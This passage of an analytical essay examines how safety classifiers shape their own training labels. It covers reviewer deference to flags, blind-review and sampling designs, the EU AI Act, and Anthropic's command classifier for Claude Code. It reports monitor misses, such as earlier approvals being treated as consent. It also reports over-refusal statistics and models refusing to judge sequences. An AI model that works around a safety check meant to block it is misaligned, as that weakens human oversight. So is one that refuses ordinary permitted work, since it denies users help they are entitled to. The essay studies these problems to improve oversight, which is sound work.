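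Users may make the gap permanent. A parent who asks for a standard dose and is told twice to "ask a pharmacist" will probably stop asking, and then the traffic won't include even the questions.

Several things could stop this in practice. The classifier's score is usually only one part of the reward, and if users or raters strongly prefer leaflet answers, $\lambda$ may be zero or negative. Older models still write such answers, so a developer that passes blocked questions to an older model could have people label its replies. A developer can also write the missing examples itself, as *HaloGuard 1.0* does for the legitimate side of each rule, but then someone has to think of package leaflets, which ordinary traffic would have included anyway.

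AI systems that take actions face a version of the same gap even without further training. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks a programming agent's commands. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent gets an instruction to look for a safer path. The classifier blocks about 0.4 percent of harmless commands, and the agent usually finds an alternative after such a mistake. Users therefore lose little time, but they also have less reason to report the mistake.

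### Narrowing and distortion

The leaflet answers are an example of narrowing, in which fewer kinds of behaviour count as acceptable. The boundary can also move so that it permits some things it should forbid, which is better called distortion. Both can happen at once. Suppose the 205 users who lose their leaflet answers in the first round ask again through a story about a character of a certain age. For questions of this kind, 30 percent of answers break the policy and the classifier flags only 5 percent. Real violations among these users' answers rise from 41 to about 62, while recorded violations fall by about 200, so the assistant looks safer in the developer's figures even though it now gives more forbidden advice.

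A bias towards permissiveness is most plausible where the labels come from users who want to get on with their work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked for permission before running many commands. Users accepted 93 percent of these prompts according to the engineering account, and 97 percent according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, they rejected 39 percent of the agent's plans, so they do not approve everything they are shown.

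A high approval rate could simply mean that most commands are safe. To find out, Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers worked on coding tasks and each met one clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The gap is very large, even considering that the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, and that Anthropic published the result to explain why it was making the classifier the default.

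Suppose that approvals became training labels, and that 100 of 100,000 permission prompts concerned dangerous commands. At the testers' rate, users would approve 86 of those 100, and so label them acceptable. With an overall approval rate of 97 percent, users would reject 3,000 prompts, of which only 14 would concern dangerous commands. A classifier trained on these labels would learn mostly to recognise commands that programmers find annoying, rather than dangerous ones.

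Anthropic does not say in either account that approvals serve as labels. The engineering account describes the classifier as a general language model following a fixed written prompt, which users can adapt with their own rules. A careless approval can still make it more likely to allow a later command in the same session. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something earlier in the session as consent, sometimes the user's approval of a similar action.

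The test data also depend on what people notice. Anthropic measured how often the classifier missed dangerous actions using 52 real cases in which an employee had denied the agent's action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The classifier missed 17 percent, or about nine. The set could not include dangerous actions that an employee approved and nobody noticed, so the true miss rate could be higher or lower.

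Anthropic's comparison of real sessions has a similar limit. It covered only sessions that a safety pipeline had already flagged, and a model graded the harm. Harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the sessions with the classifier. These percentages depend on what else the pipeline flagged in each group, and they exclude any harm it missed.

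Human decisions are becoming rarer. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent now works nine times longer between interruptions. Before the change, 62 percent of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command. A developer that later wants human labels for these actions will have to ask people for them.

### Over-refusal as a possible symptom

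If narrowing is happening, we would expect assistants to refuse more harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. Safety training can cause this. *UpSafe°C* (2025) compares a language model before and after ordinary safety fine-tuning, using harmless prompts that look risky. Full refusals rose from 26.2 to 39.9 percent on one set of prompts and from 2.9 to 12.2 percent on another. The paper's own method led to smaller increases, to 30.1 and 5.9 percent, partly because the model more often gave a partial answer.

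That measurement covers one round of training on one model. It supports the step in the leaflet example where training makes acceptable answers rarer, but it doesn't show a loop, because nobody collected labels from the new model to train another classifier.

Refusal rates vary widely between developers. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about protein design. The prompts came in sets of three that asked for the same task and differed mainly in the target protein: a harmless human protein, one from a borderline pathogen, and one with potential for misuse. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1 to 94.6 percent.

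A refusal rate alone can't distinguish caution from narrowing, so the researchers also calculated Youden's $J$, which is roughly the share of risky prompts that a model refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses. A model that refuses 90 percent of both scores zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest $J$, 0.79, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 had a $J$ 65 percent lower than that of earlier versions and was no better at detecting risky prompts.

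Narrowing would produce a drop like that, but other things could too. Nearly all of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign that something in the company's service produced them, rather than the model's own reasoning about each case. If so, the model might still be able to write the answers, and changing a threshold could bring them back.

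Some over-refusal is also deliberate. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it set its classifiers to trigger on requests it knew were likely to be harmless, and that it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. A developer with such a policy accepts some wrong blocks. These blocks become label errors if the system later stores them as violations, because the stored data doesn't record that the developer expected many of these requests to be harmless.

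Distinguishing a loop from a deliberate margin would require tracking the same kinds of harmless request across several versions of a classifier and an assistant. If refusals spread while the policy and the threshold stayed the same, that would suggest a loop. Current tests are poorly suited to detecting this. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that most of them count wrong refusals one prompt at a time and cannot show whether a small change of wording flips the decision. A benchmark might include one leaflet question that the assistant answers but omit twenty rewordings that it would refuse.

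### Measured links and inferred ones

The evidence for the individual steps of the loop is uneven.

| Step | Standing for AI behaviour | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Raters follow an AI's verdict on AI outputs | Measured, for factual accuracy | Jain and colleagues |
| Safety training makes harmless answers rarer | Measured, for one round | *UpSafe°C* |
| Flags determine which violations people find | Inferred | Wikipedia edits |
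| Labels altered by a classifier damage its successor | Inferred | Simulations with hospital records |
| The missing answers prevent later correction | Inferred | The arithmetic of the leaflet example |

The measured steps involve different models and tasks, so their effects should not be multiplied together. Weidener and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the mix of refusals in a model's training data correlates strongly with its behaviour in use. This finding supports the general idea that labels shape behaviour, but it is not evidence about whether a classifier shaped the labels.

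### Models in place of reviewers

A developer might replace its reviewers with language models to try to get rid of deference. One clear advantage of models is their consistency over a long session. In Anthropic's study, testers rejected about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the model used as a classifier blocked the same share throughout.

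But models also respond to cues unrelated to the item they are judging. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple tested this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) by asking five open models to choose the better of two summaries of the same document. In the key comparison, one language model had written both summaries. Two people checked 100 pairs from the study and found no clear winner in 94 and 92 of them, respectively. The models first chose without labels, then with a label that attributed the first summary to a language model and the second to an older summarising program.

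| Instructions to the judge | Shift towards the first summary when the labels appeared |
|---|---|
| Give a verdict directly | 29–51 percentage points |
| Consider four criteria, then give a verdict | 55–71 percentage points |
| Write down evidence, then score from that evidence only | 0–1 percentage point |

Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made them more susceptible, perhaps because it gave them more ways to justify the labelled choice. Making them settle on their evidence first almost removed the effect. It also led them to call a tie in 82 to 94 percent of unlabelled comparisons, which was the right answer for these pairs. In a review system, a judge that abstains on close cases would leave the contested answers without labels.

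The experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears that the judges prefer language models' work. When Tapwal and colleagues swapped the labels, all five judges' direct verdicts still shifted towards the first summary in the reported counts, and the paper's tables are inconsistent about what this means. The judges may have been reacting to the presence of any label. The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The experiment does show that irrelevant text can change a large share of verdicts.

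Other evidence supports this, including the earlier result that GPT-4.1, a much more capable judge, corrected fewer errors when it could see the wrong label. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) found that arbitrary numbers in a question usually shifted the answers of six small models towards those numbers, though by very different amounts. The paper also cites studies in which a model's earlier ratings influenced its later ones, so a judge that scores many answers in one session may anchor on its own first score.

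A developer can control everything a model receives as input, which isn't possible with a person. Anthropic's command classifier, for example, receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. It performed worse on the set of 52 dangerous actions when its input included the explanations and the results of earlier commands. A developer can just as easily remove an older classifier's score from a model judge's input, and can run the judge with and without the score to count how many verdicts change.

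Removing the score doesn't help if the judge learned from assisted labels. In the medical example, deference raised the share of acceptable answers that reviewers mark as violations from 10 to 37 percent. A judge trained to reproduce the assisted labels would also mark about 37 percent, even when shown no flag. Testing it with and without the score would show no difference, because it learned the deference in training. Jain and colleagues note that developers still use human input to train AI raters and human judgments to evaluate them, so this can happen wherever those people see an AI's verdict first.

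Replacing people with models can also create gaps in the labels, because a model may decline to judge. In *BioFirewall* (2026), three of Anthropic's models screened biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 83 percent of the toxins and 38 percent of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76 percent and 7 percent, respectively. Claude Haiku 4.5 never refused, but it answered "allow" for every sequence except one, which was harmless.

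Engineers would have to decide how to record the refusals. With 1,000 toxins and 1,000 harmless sequences, dropping Sonnet 5's refusals leaves 172 toxins and 624 harmless sequences, so the share of toxins in the training data falls from 50 to 22 percent. Labelling every refused sequence as dangerous would mislabel about 376 harmless ones. In the study, the choice between these two options changed the measured detection rate by an order of magnitude. The refusals probably come from the models' own safety training or from classifiers placed in front of them. If so, one set of decisions about acceptable AI behaviour determines which labels are available for the next set.

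## Blind review and records of what the reviewer saw

To measure how much a classifier influences its reviewers, a developer has to hide its output from them for some items and compare those labels with the ones from ordinary review. The developer can't measure this influence from ordinary review labels alone, however many there are.

### Why agreement does not reveal deference

Developers can easily count how often reviewers agree with the classifier. In the review band of the medical example, every answer carries a flag, so the agreement rate is the share that reviewers mark as violations, 58 percent. Many combinations of deferring to the flag and judging independently could produce that figure.

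| Deference rate | Share reviewers would call violations unaided | Agreement with the flags |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 58% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 58% |
| 0.58 | 0% | 58% |

In the last row, reviewers would have cleared every answer unaided, and all the agreement comes from copying the classifier. A rise in agreement is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that the classifier has improved or that reviewers are copying it more.

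Test questions with known answers may not reveal deference either. Schroeder and colleagues gave annotators test questions on which at least 13 of 15 people had agreed in a trial. Annotators failed 11.6 percent of them, with no significant difference between the groups, even though the suggestions changed many labels on the other excerpts. Test questions tend to be clear cases, and reviewers probably defer more on unclear ones.

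A second model is a poor substitute for an unaided person, because two models can agree with each other and still differ from people in the same way. In the same experiment, Llama's labels had an average F1 score of 0.62 against GPT-4's, but each model scored below 0.5 against the unaided annotators.

### Hiding the score for 400 answers

A blind review of the medical assistant's answers could work like this:

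1. Before anyone reviews the week's 8,000 flagged answers, engineers draw 400 of them at random.
2. For these answers, the reviewing tool hides the score, the flag, any suggested rule or highlighted passage, and all earlier verdicts.
3. The tool distributes them at random among the same reviewers who judge the other 7,600, under the same policy.
4. Engineers compare the share of violations in the two sets of labels.

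Hiding the flag does not blind reviewers if they know that everything in their queue was flagged. The tool can prevent this by mixing in some released answers, and it should not sort the queue by score.

Suppose reviewers mark 160 of the 400 answers as violations. The blind share $B$ is then 40 percent, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.6/400}$, or about 2.5 percentage points. The assisted share $A$ is 58 percent, with a standard error of only 0.6 points because there are so many assisted labels. Chance could hardly produce a gap of 18 points. Solving the earlier deference formula for $d$ gives

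$$d = \frac{A-B}{1-B} = \frac{0.58-0.40}{1-0.40} = 0.30.$$

The standard error of this estimate is about 0.03, so the data are compatible with deference rates between roughly 0.24 and 0.36. With only 100 blind labels, the range would be about 0.19 to 0.41.

The formula applies only when every item carries a flag. If reviewers see the verdict "acceptable" on some items, engineers have to analyse those items separately with $d = (B-A)/B$, because copying that verdict lowers the share of violations.

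Blind review adds little work because the 400 answers were due for review anyway, and the only extra reading is the released answers mixed in with them. In Schroeder and colleagues' second set of conversations, from Boston, people spent less time on an excerpt unaided (72 seconds) than with suggestions (84 seconds). At the error rates assumed earlier, reviewers working without the classifier's help would miss four or five more of the 150 violations among the 400 answers, but would wrongly mark about 68 fewer acceptable answers as violations.

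A sample of this size measures average deference but cannot show which kinds of answers it is concentrated in. If the developer sent its 250 weekly leaflet answers to reviewers, a 5 percent sample would contain 12 or 13 of them, too few to tell whether deference on leaflet answers exceeds the 38 percent at which a wrong flag sustains itself. Engineers who suspect high deference on a particular kind of answer should draw a larger blind sample of those answers.

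### What the estimate assumes

The comparison is valid only if both groups of reviewers apply the same policy. If the developer tightened its rule on dosing advice after collecting the blind labels, the assisted labels would contain more violations for that reason alone, and the increase would look like deference.

The blind reviewers must also be comparable to the ordinary reviewers. A developer's most experienced staff may be stricter than the others. If they do the blind review and mark 45 percent of the answers as violations, the estimate falls to 0.24, even though the ordinary reviewers copy the flag as often as before. Assigning reviewers at random avoids this problem.

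The least plausible assumption is that reviewers defer to the flag equally on all items. Suppose half the answers in the band are fairly clear. Reviewers would label 10 percent of them violations unaided, and they copy the flag on 20 percent. The other half are contested, with an unaided violation rate of 70 percent, and reviewers copy the flag on 60 percent. The blind and assisted shares are again 40 and 58 percent, so the estimate is still 0.30, although reviewers copy the flag on 40 percent of all answers. The estimate is lower because the formula measures how often the flag turns a clearance into a violation, and copying doesn't change the label when the reviewer would have chosen "violation" anyway.

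In Schroeder and colleagues' results, the influence of suggestions appears to vary by label. For "Employers", GPT-4's F1 score was 0.50 against unaided labels and 0.91 against assisted ones. For "Unmet community needs", the scores were 0.45 and 0.55. These figures are imprecise, since the unaided majority applied "Employers" to only eight excerpts, but they are a reason to estimate deference separately for each policy area.

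Even a perfect estimate of $d$ does not show whether deference makes the labels better or worse.

### Other ways to get an independent verdict

Three other designs give two or more verdicts on the same answer, at a higher cost.

| Design | Extra work for 400 flagged answers | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judgement, then the score | A second decision on each answer | Which verdicts change | The first verdict may affect the final one |
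| Second blind reviewer | 400 more readings | Which labels are doubtful | Ordinary disagreement looks similar |
| Expert adjudication | About 120 expert readings after a second review | Which verdict fits the policy better | Experts may also disagree |

A reviewer who judges an answer before seeing its score, and again afterwards, gives it both a blind and an assisted label. If reviewers first clear 240 of the 400 answers and then change 72 of those verdicts to "violation", the deference rate is 72/240, or 0.30. This estimate is about as precise as the one from separate groups, and the paired labels show which answers reviewers changed their minds about. But reviewers may defend their first verdict, or rush it because they know they will see the score, so the result may not match deference in ordinary review. A two-week gap, as in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, makes reviewers less likely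 to remember their first verdict but is hardly practical for a weekly queue.

A second reviewer can judge a sample of answers that already have assisted labels, without seeing the classifier's output or the earlier verdict. In the example, the second verdict would differ from the first on about 122 of 400 answers, or 31 percent. Two blind reviewers would also disagree on 18 percent, so deference doesn't explain all of these disagreements. Their direction is more informative. The assisted label is "violation" and the blind label is "acceptable" in about 97 of the 122, and the reverse is true in only 25. Without deference, the two numbers would be about equal.

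An expert can then decide the 122 disputed cases, preferably without knowing which reviewer saw the flag. In the example, an expert who always applied the policy correctly would side with the blind reviewer in about 83 of the 97 cases. If the expert read only the disputed cases, they would miss about ten answers on which both reviewers made the same mistake, so the expert should also read some answers on which the reviewers agreed.

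Experts cannot always give a clear verdict, as Baltay and colleagues found with X-rays. An adjudicator of AI answers should be able to record that the policy does not settle a case, because forcing a choice would hide the problem from the people who write the policy.

### What to store with each label

Blind labels are of little use if the store mixes them with assisted ones and engineers cannot tell them apart later. For each label, the developer should record:

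- the version of the classifier, its score and the threshold in force
- everything the reviewer could see, such as a flag, a suggested rule, a highlighted passage or an earlier verdict
- whether the reviewer saw it before or after making a first judgement, and what that judgement was
- whether the reviewer kept or changed the suggestion
- the version of the policy
- how the item was selected, for example by a flag, an appeal or a random draw with a known probability

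If a decision was automatic, the record should show that no person looked at the item. Storing these fields takes few resources, but someone has to build them into the reviewing tool, and engineers may not be able to reconstruct the information later. TeBlunthuis and colleagues, for example, needed server logs to recover the thresholds behind Wikipedia's flags.

Whether the reviewer changed the suggestion is especially informative. Of the 8,000 assisted labels in the medical example, 3,360 are "acceptable", which contradicts the flag, so they can't be copies of it. The other 4,640 are "violation", and about 2,400 of those are copies, but a single record doesn't show whether its label is a copy or a genuine agreement. Engineers can't solve this by training only on labels that reviewers changed, because all of those labels are "acceptable".

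### Training on labels that may be copies

The simplest approach is to exclude assisted labels and train only on blind ones. The classifier does not influence the errors in blind labels, but there are far fewer of them. In the example, the training data falls from 8,000 labels a week to 400, and rare kinds of answer may hardly appear. Excluding suspect labels worked well in Adam and colleagues' hospital simulation, but only because the older data still included clean positive examples.

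Giving assisted labels less weight keeps more of the data but also some of the error. If each assisted label counts one tenth as much as a blind one, the 7,600 assisted labels still make up about two thirds of the total weight. The weighted share of violations is then 52 percent, compared with 40 percent in the blind labels. This has the same effect as lowering the deference rate from 0.30 to about 0.20.

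Engineers can also use the estimated deference rate to correct the assisted labels. If a share $A$ of the labels for some kind of flagged answer say "violation", the unaided rate is

$$u = \frac{A-d}{1-d}.$$

For leaflet answers with 44 percent recorded violations and a deference rate of 0.3, this gives the correct rate of 20 percent. The same correction works during training, without sorting answers into kinds. The new classifier estimates the probability $h$ that reviewers would call an answer a violation on their own, and engineers compare the recorded label with $d + (1-d)h$ instead of with $h$. The classifier can then fit the assisted labels without reproducing the average effect of the flag.

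This correction needs no review beyond the blind sample, but it assumes reviewers defer equally often on every item. In the example with clear and contested answers, applying the average deference rate of 0.30 to both halves gives an unaided rate of 83 percent for the contested answers, instead of the true 70 percent, and slightly less than zero for the clear ones, instead of 10 percent. The correction also magnifies random variation. When the unaided rate is 40 percent, engineers need about twice as many labels to match the precision of blind labels if the deference rate is 0.3, and about 23 times as many if it is 0.9. If reviewers always copy the flag, no correction can recover their own judgement from the labels.

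All three methods bring the training data closer to reviewers' unaided judgement, but they don't correct reviewers' own mistakes. If adjudication shows that the classifier labels some kind of answer more accurately than reviewers do, the assisted labels for that kind may be worth keeping unchanged.

### A library of cases and a 95 percent rule

*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a moderation system from the social network Xiaohongshu that uses blind review to build its first set of labels. To decide about a new post, the system finds up to 16 similar cases in a library, and each case that is similar enough to the post votes for its recorded label. Wrong labels therefore affect decisions directly, but moderators can also correct them without retraining a model.

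Twenty senior moderators label the initial cases in five rounds. In each round, a random 10 percent of the labels go through double-blind review, which presumably means that neither moderator sees the other's verdict. The batch passes only if agreement exceeds 95 percent. Otherwise, moderators revise the labels and the review starts again.

Moderators audit a sample of each batch of cases added later from live operation. The batch becomes eligible for the library if at least 95 percent of the sampled labels match their verdicts. Batches that fail stay in a separate store for correction. Lu and colleagues do not say whether the auditors judge each case before seeing its recorded label. If auditors can see the label and copy it 30 percent of the time, a batch with blind agreement of about 93 percent would reach the 95 percent mark. If they copy it two thirds of the time, blind agreement of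 85 percent would be enough.

Each case in the library has a label, a written rationale and a similarity threshold, but no field for what the moderator saw. The system does track label revisions when the policy changes, which matters because one policy revision in the researchers' test changed the correct label for 10,000 of 50,000 posts.

The 95 percent rule is hard to meet for contested cases. If a share $u$ of moderators would call some kind of post a violation, two moderators judging independently agree with probability $1-2u(1-u)$. This reaches 95 percent only if $u$ is below about 2.6 percent or above about 97.4 percent. If $u$ is 40 percent, they agree 52 percent of the time. If moderators agree on 99 percent of all other posts, such contested posts can make up at most about 8.5 percent of a batch that is still expected to pass.

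When a batch fails, moderators may discuss the difficult posts and settle on a shared interpretation. That is a good result if they write the interpretation down and the people responsible for the policy accept it. But they may instead adopt the view of the majority or of the most senior person. The final labels look unanimous either way and don't show that the posts were contested. Lu and colleagues note that the agreement rate measures the consistency of the labels, not the accuracy of the model.

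The effect on later decisions depends on what else is in the library. If a contested kind of post never enters the library and no other case is similar enough to count in the vote, the system refers new posts of that kind to a person, which is probably the best outcome. If clearer cases are similar enough, they determine the vote, and the result doesn't show that moderators disagreed. A developer could avoid this by keeping each moderator's blind verdict and marking contested cases as contested, instead of requiring moderators to agree before a case can enter the library.

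### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act addresses both automation bias and feedback loops, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14(4)(b), part of the article on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

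Warning people about automation bias may not be enough to prevent deference. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, annotators who knew that the suggested tags came from an AI followed them about as closely as the other assisted groups did. Knowing the source of a suggestion is not quite the same as knowing about automation bias, but the result is a reason to measure deference as well as give warnings.

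Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how difficult the awareness requirement is to enforce and how responsibility is divided between a system's provider and the organisation that deploys it. They propose that the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to the state of research on automation bias. Such a standard could require a blind sample, which a regulator could check.

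Article 15(4) deals with outputs that influence a system's later inputs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes these feedback loops as cycles in which a model's outputs change the data it later receives. A copied flag changes an item's label but not the item itself, so it is less clear that Article 15(4) covers it. A developer who retrains on reviewers' decisions should check the provision's exact wording before deciding whether it applies.

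High-risk systems fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including some in law enforcement, education, migration and the administration of justice. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices, and an AI system can be high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one. Annex III does not list content moderation or the screening of an AI assistant's answers, so neither article would apply to most of the classifiers discussed so far. A hospital's warning system is more likely to count as high-risk.

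The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these rules, partly because the technical standards were late, but did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 15. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered through Annex I. For Annex I systems, the Commission can limit particular requirements where product law already gives at least equivalent protection.

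Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is debatable whether replacing a classifier with one retrained on new labels is a significant design change. If it is not, a system could be retrained many times without coming under either article.

In a student thesis, *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, Deman (2026) argues that the Act also leaves a gap for emergent bias, which arises while a system is in use. For systems outside the high-risk group, one of the 2026 amendments, Article 4a(2), allows providers and deployers to use sensitive personal data such as ethnicity, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct certain harmful biases, especially where outputs influence later inputs. A developer could then check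 whether wrong labels affect one ethnic group more than others, but the provision does not require anyone to do so.

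## Random review of decisions the classifier made alone

Blind review can measure the classifier's influence only on answers that reach a person, which leaves out 92,000 of the 100,000 weekly answers in the medical example. A developer can get labels for some of these answers by having people judge a random sample. Appeals also send a few blocked answers to a reviewer, but only those that users notice and contest. In a random review, the engineers decide how likely each answer is to be read.

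### Known probabilities and weights

The engineers assign each answer $i$ a probability of selection, $\pi_i$, and use a random number generator to select answers with those probabilities. The probabilities can differ between answers as long as the engineers record them. Reviewers judge the selected answers without seeing the score or the system's decision. The engineers then weight each verdict by $1/\pi_i$, so an answer selected with a probability of 1 in 20 represents 20 answers.

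Let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't, and let $R_i$ be 1 if the draw selects it and 0 otherwise. The estimated number of violations is

$$\hat V = \sum_i \frac{R_i\, y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Over many draws, $R_i$ averages $\pi_i$, so the average estimate is

$$E[\hat V] = \sum_i \frac{\pi_i\, y_i}{\pi_i} = \sum_i y_i,$$

which is the true number. The probabilities cancel, so the estimate is unbiased even if the engineers based them on a bad classifier's scores. A bad choice of probabilities makes the estimate vary more from draw to draw, but doesn't make it too high or too low on average.

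The cancellation fails for any answer with a zero probability of review, because its $R_i$ is always 0 and there is no verdict to weight. Suppose the developer considers the 500 highest-scoring blocks too obvious to check, and 150 of the 200 wrong blocks are among them. Estimates from a random review of the other 1,500 will average about 50 wrong blocks instead of 200. A larger sample will make the estimates vary less, but it won't correct this error.

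### What 1,000 extra readings can show

Suppose the developer draws 100 of the 2,000 blocked answers and 900 of the 90,000 released ones, and assume for now that the reviewers make no mistakes. They should find about 10 acceptable answers among the 100 blocked ones. Each represents 20 blocked answers, so finding 10 would give an estimate of 200 wrong blocks. The number found varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.1 \times 0.9} = 3$, so the estimate has a standard error of $20 \times 3 = 60$.

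Among the 900 released answers, the reviewers should find about 9 violations. Each represents 100 violations, so the estimate is 900 missed violations, with a standard error of about $100 \times 3 = 300$. One week's review therefore gives a range of 80 to 320 for wrong blocks and 300 to 1,500 for missed violations. These ranges are wide, but both numbers had appeared to be zero in the stored labels. The classifier's recall, which had appeared to be 100 percent, is now estimated at 84 percent, with a plausible range of about 76 to 94 percent. Averaging four weekly samples would halve both standard errors.

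Reviewers do make mistakes, and where violations are rare this matters a great deal. At the error rates assumed earlier, reviewers would mark 10 percent of the 891 acceptable released answers as violations, or about 89, and correctly mark about 8 of the 9 real ones. The estimate would be 9,700 violations instead of 900. There is a standard correction for this. If $r$ is the share of violations that reviewers catch, $f$ is the share of acceptable items they wrongly mark, and $q$ is the recorded share of violations, the true share is

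$$\frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

With $q = 0.108$, $f = 0.1$ and $r = 0.9$, this gives the correct 1 percent. But the standard error grows to about 1,160 answers, more than the number being estimated. Sending the 97 answers marked as violations to an expert works better. If the expert makes no mistakes, 8 are confirmed as violations and the estimate is about 800, slightly low because nobody rechecks the violation the first reviewers missed. An expert check also helps with blocked answers, where ordinary reviewers would clear 18 of the 100 and only 9 of those would really be acceptable.

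### Sampling more heavily at some scores

Reviewers who read a uniform sample of the released answers spend most of their time on obviously harmless ones. Suppose 10,000 of the 90,000 released answers have scores just below the flagging threshold and contain 600 of the missed violations, while the other 80,000 contain 300. The developer can split the 900 readings between the two groups in different ways.

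| Readings just below the threshold | Readings among the rest | Violations found, on average | Standard error of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800 | 9 | 294 |
| 300 | 600 | 20 | 242 |
| 500 | 400 | 32 | 267 |
| 850 | 50 | 51 | 696 |

Moderate oversampling near the threshold finds more violations and gives a better estimate. In the last row, each of the 50 low-scoring answers represents 1,600. In about five weeks out of six, reviewers find no violations among those 50, and the estimate is around 600. In the remaining weeks, they usually find one, and the estimate jumps to about 2,200. The estimate is still right on average, but a single week's figure isn't very useful.

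Pinterest uses scores in this way to measure prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give each item $j$ a sampling weight of

$$w_j = C_j^{\nu}\,(s_j^{\gamma} + \epsilon),$$

where $C_j$ is its number of views that day and $s_j$ is its risk score. The probability of drawing an item is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. Setting $\nu$ and $\gamma$ to zero gives every item the same chance. Pinterest sets both to 1, so that popular and suspicious items are more likely to enter the sample, and the estimate then divides by the probabilities to remove this preference.

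The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps every probability above zero, and its size affects how often low-scoring items are drawn. With an $\epsilon$ of 0.01, an item scored 0.5 is about 50 times as likely to be drawn as an equally popular item scored 0.0001. With a negligible $\epsilon$, it is 5,000 times as likely. Dobi and colleagues recommend a value below the lowest score observed. That meets the mathematical requirement, but the sample will hardly ever include violations to which the classifier gives very low scores, which are the ones a developer most needs to find.

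Pinterest uses a language model to label its sample, which makes daily measurement affordable. The company reports that operational costs are less than a tenth of those of human review. Specialists check the model against human majority votes before a metric goes into use, and a random subsample helps monitor it afterwards. The engineers' top priority is reducing false positives. If 0.1 percent of views go to violations and the model wrongly marks 0.1 percent of all other views, about half of the views it marks are false positives.

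### Training on the weighted labels

Random review can correct the next classifier's training data as well as measure the current classifier's errors. In the training data, each of the 8,000 flagged answers counts once, each of the 100 blocked answers counts 20 times, and each of the 900 released answers counts 100 times. With these weights, they represent all 100,000 answers, with the right proportion of each kind on average.

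The engineers must also stop storing blocked answers as violations when no one has reviewed them. A random 5 percent of the blocks would include 12 or 13 of the 250 leaflet answers, about 10 of them acceptable. If the other 237 or so stay in the store as violations, 96 percent of the leaflet labels would still be violations, compared with about 20 percent if the engineers leave those answers out. A dozen labels is a small sample, but every wrongly blocked answer in it would quote a leaflet, which should be enough to prompt a larger review of answers that do.

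Weighting has a price in training too. A common measure is the effective sample size,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is now the number of times label $i$ counts. For the 9,000 labels in the example it is about 1,100, so for estimating an overall average, they are roughly as informative as 1,100 equally weighted labels. One mistake on a released answer also counts as much as 100 mistakes on flagged ones, which is another reason to have experts check the rare verdicts. Engineers often limit the largest weights to make training more stable, but this brings back some of the bias.

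### How an exploration algorithm chooses what to review

Random sampling chooses items without using what the developer already knows. Exploration algorithms instead send reviewers items whose labels would be informative. Many treat the choice of items as a bandit problem, in which a program learns about an option only by trying it.

Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, describe a bandit that Meta used to rank posts for human review. Meta had many risk models, some trained on reviewers' past labels and others written by hand, and their scores were not comparable. The algorithm learns how much severity each score really indicates:

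1. It divides each model's scores into ranges. For range $j$ of model $i$, it estimates a factor $\hat\beta_{ij}$ that converts the score into expected severity.
2. It calculates a margin of uncertainty, $u_{ij} = \sigma_{ij}\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/\sum x^2}$. The sum covers the scores $x$ of the posts in that range that people have already reviewed, $\sigma_{ij}$ measures how much their severity varies, and $\delta$ sets the level of confidence. More labels make the margin smaller.
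3. For a new post, it multiplies each model's score by $\hat\beta_{ij} + u_{ij}$ and takes the largest result as the post's severity. This is deliberately optimistic about how useful a review will be.
4. If the result is above zero, the basic version sends the post to a reviewer. The production version ranks posts instead, and also considers how fast they are gaining views.
5. The reviewer's verdict updates the factor and the margin.

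Suppose two models each give a post a score of 0.5, with $\sigma = 0.4$ and $\delta = 0.05$. An established model has 300 labels in that range, a factor of 0.6 and a margin of 0.08, so its post gets a severity of $0.5 \times 0.68 = 0.34$. A new model has only three labels and a factor of 0.2, but its margin is 0.8, so its post gets a severity of 0.5 and is reviewed first. If reviewers find the new model's next nine posts acceptable, showing that the model is a poor guide, its factor falls to 0.05 and its margin to 0.4. Its posts then get a severity of about 0.23 and drop below the established model's.

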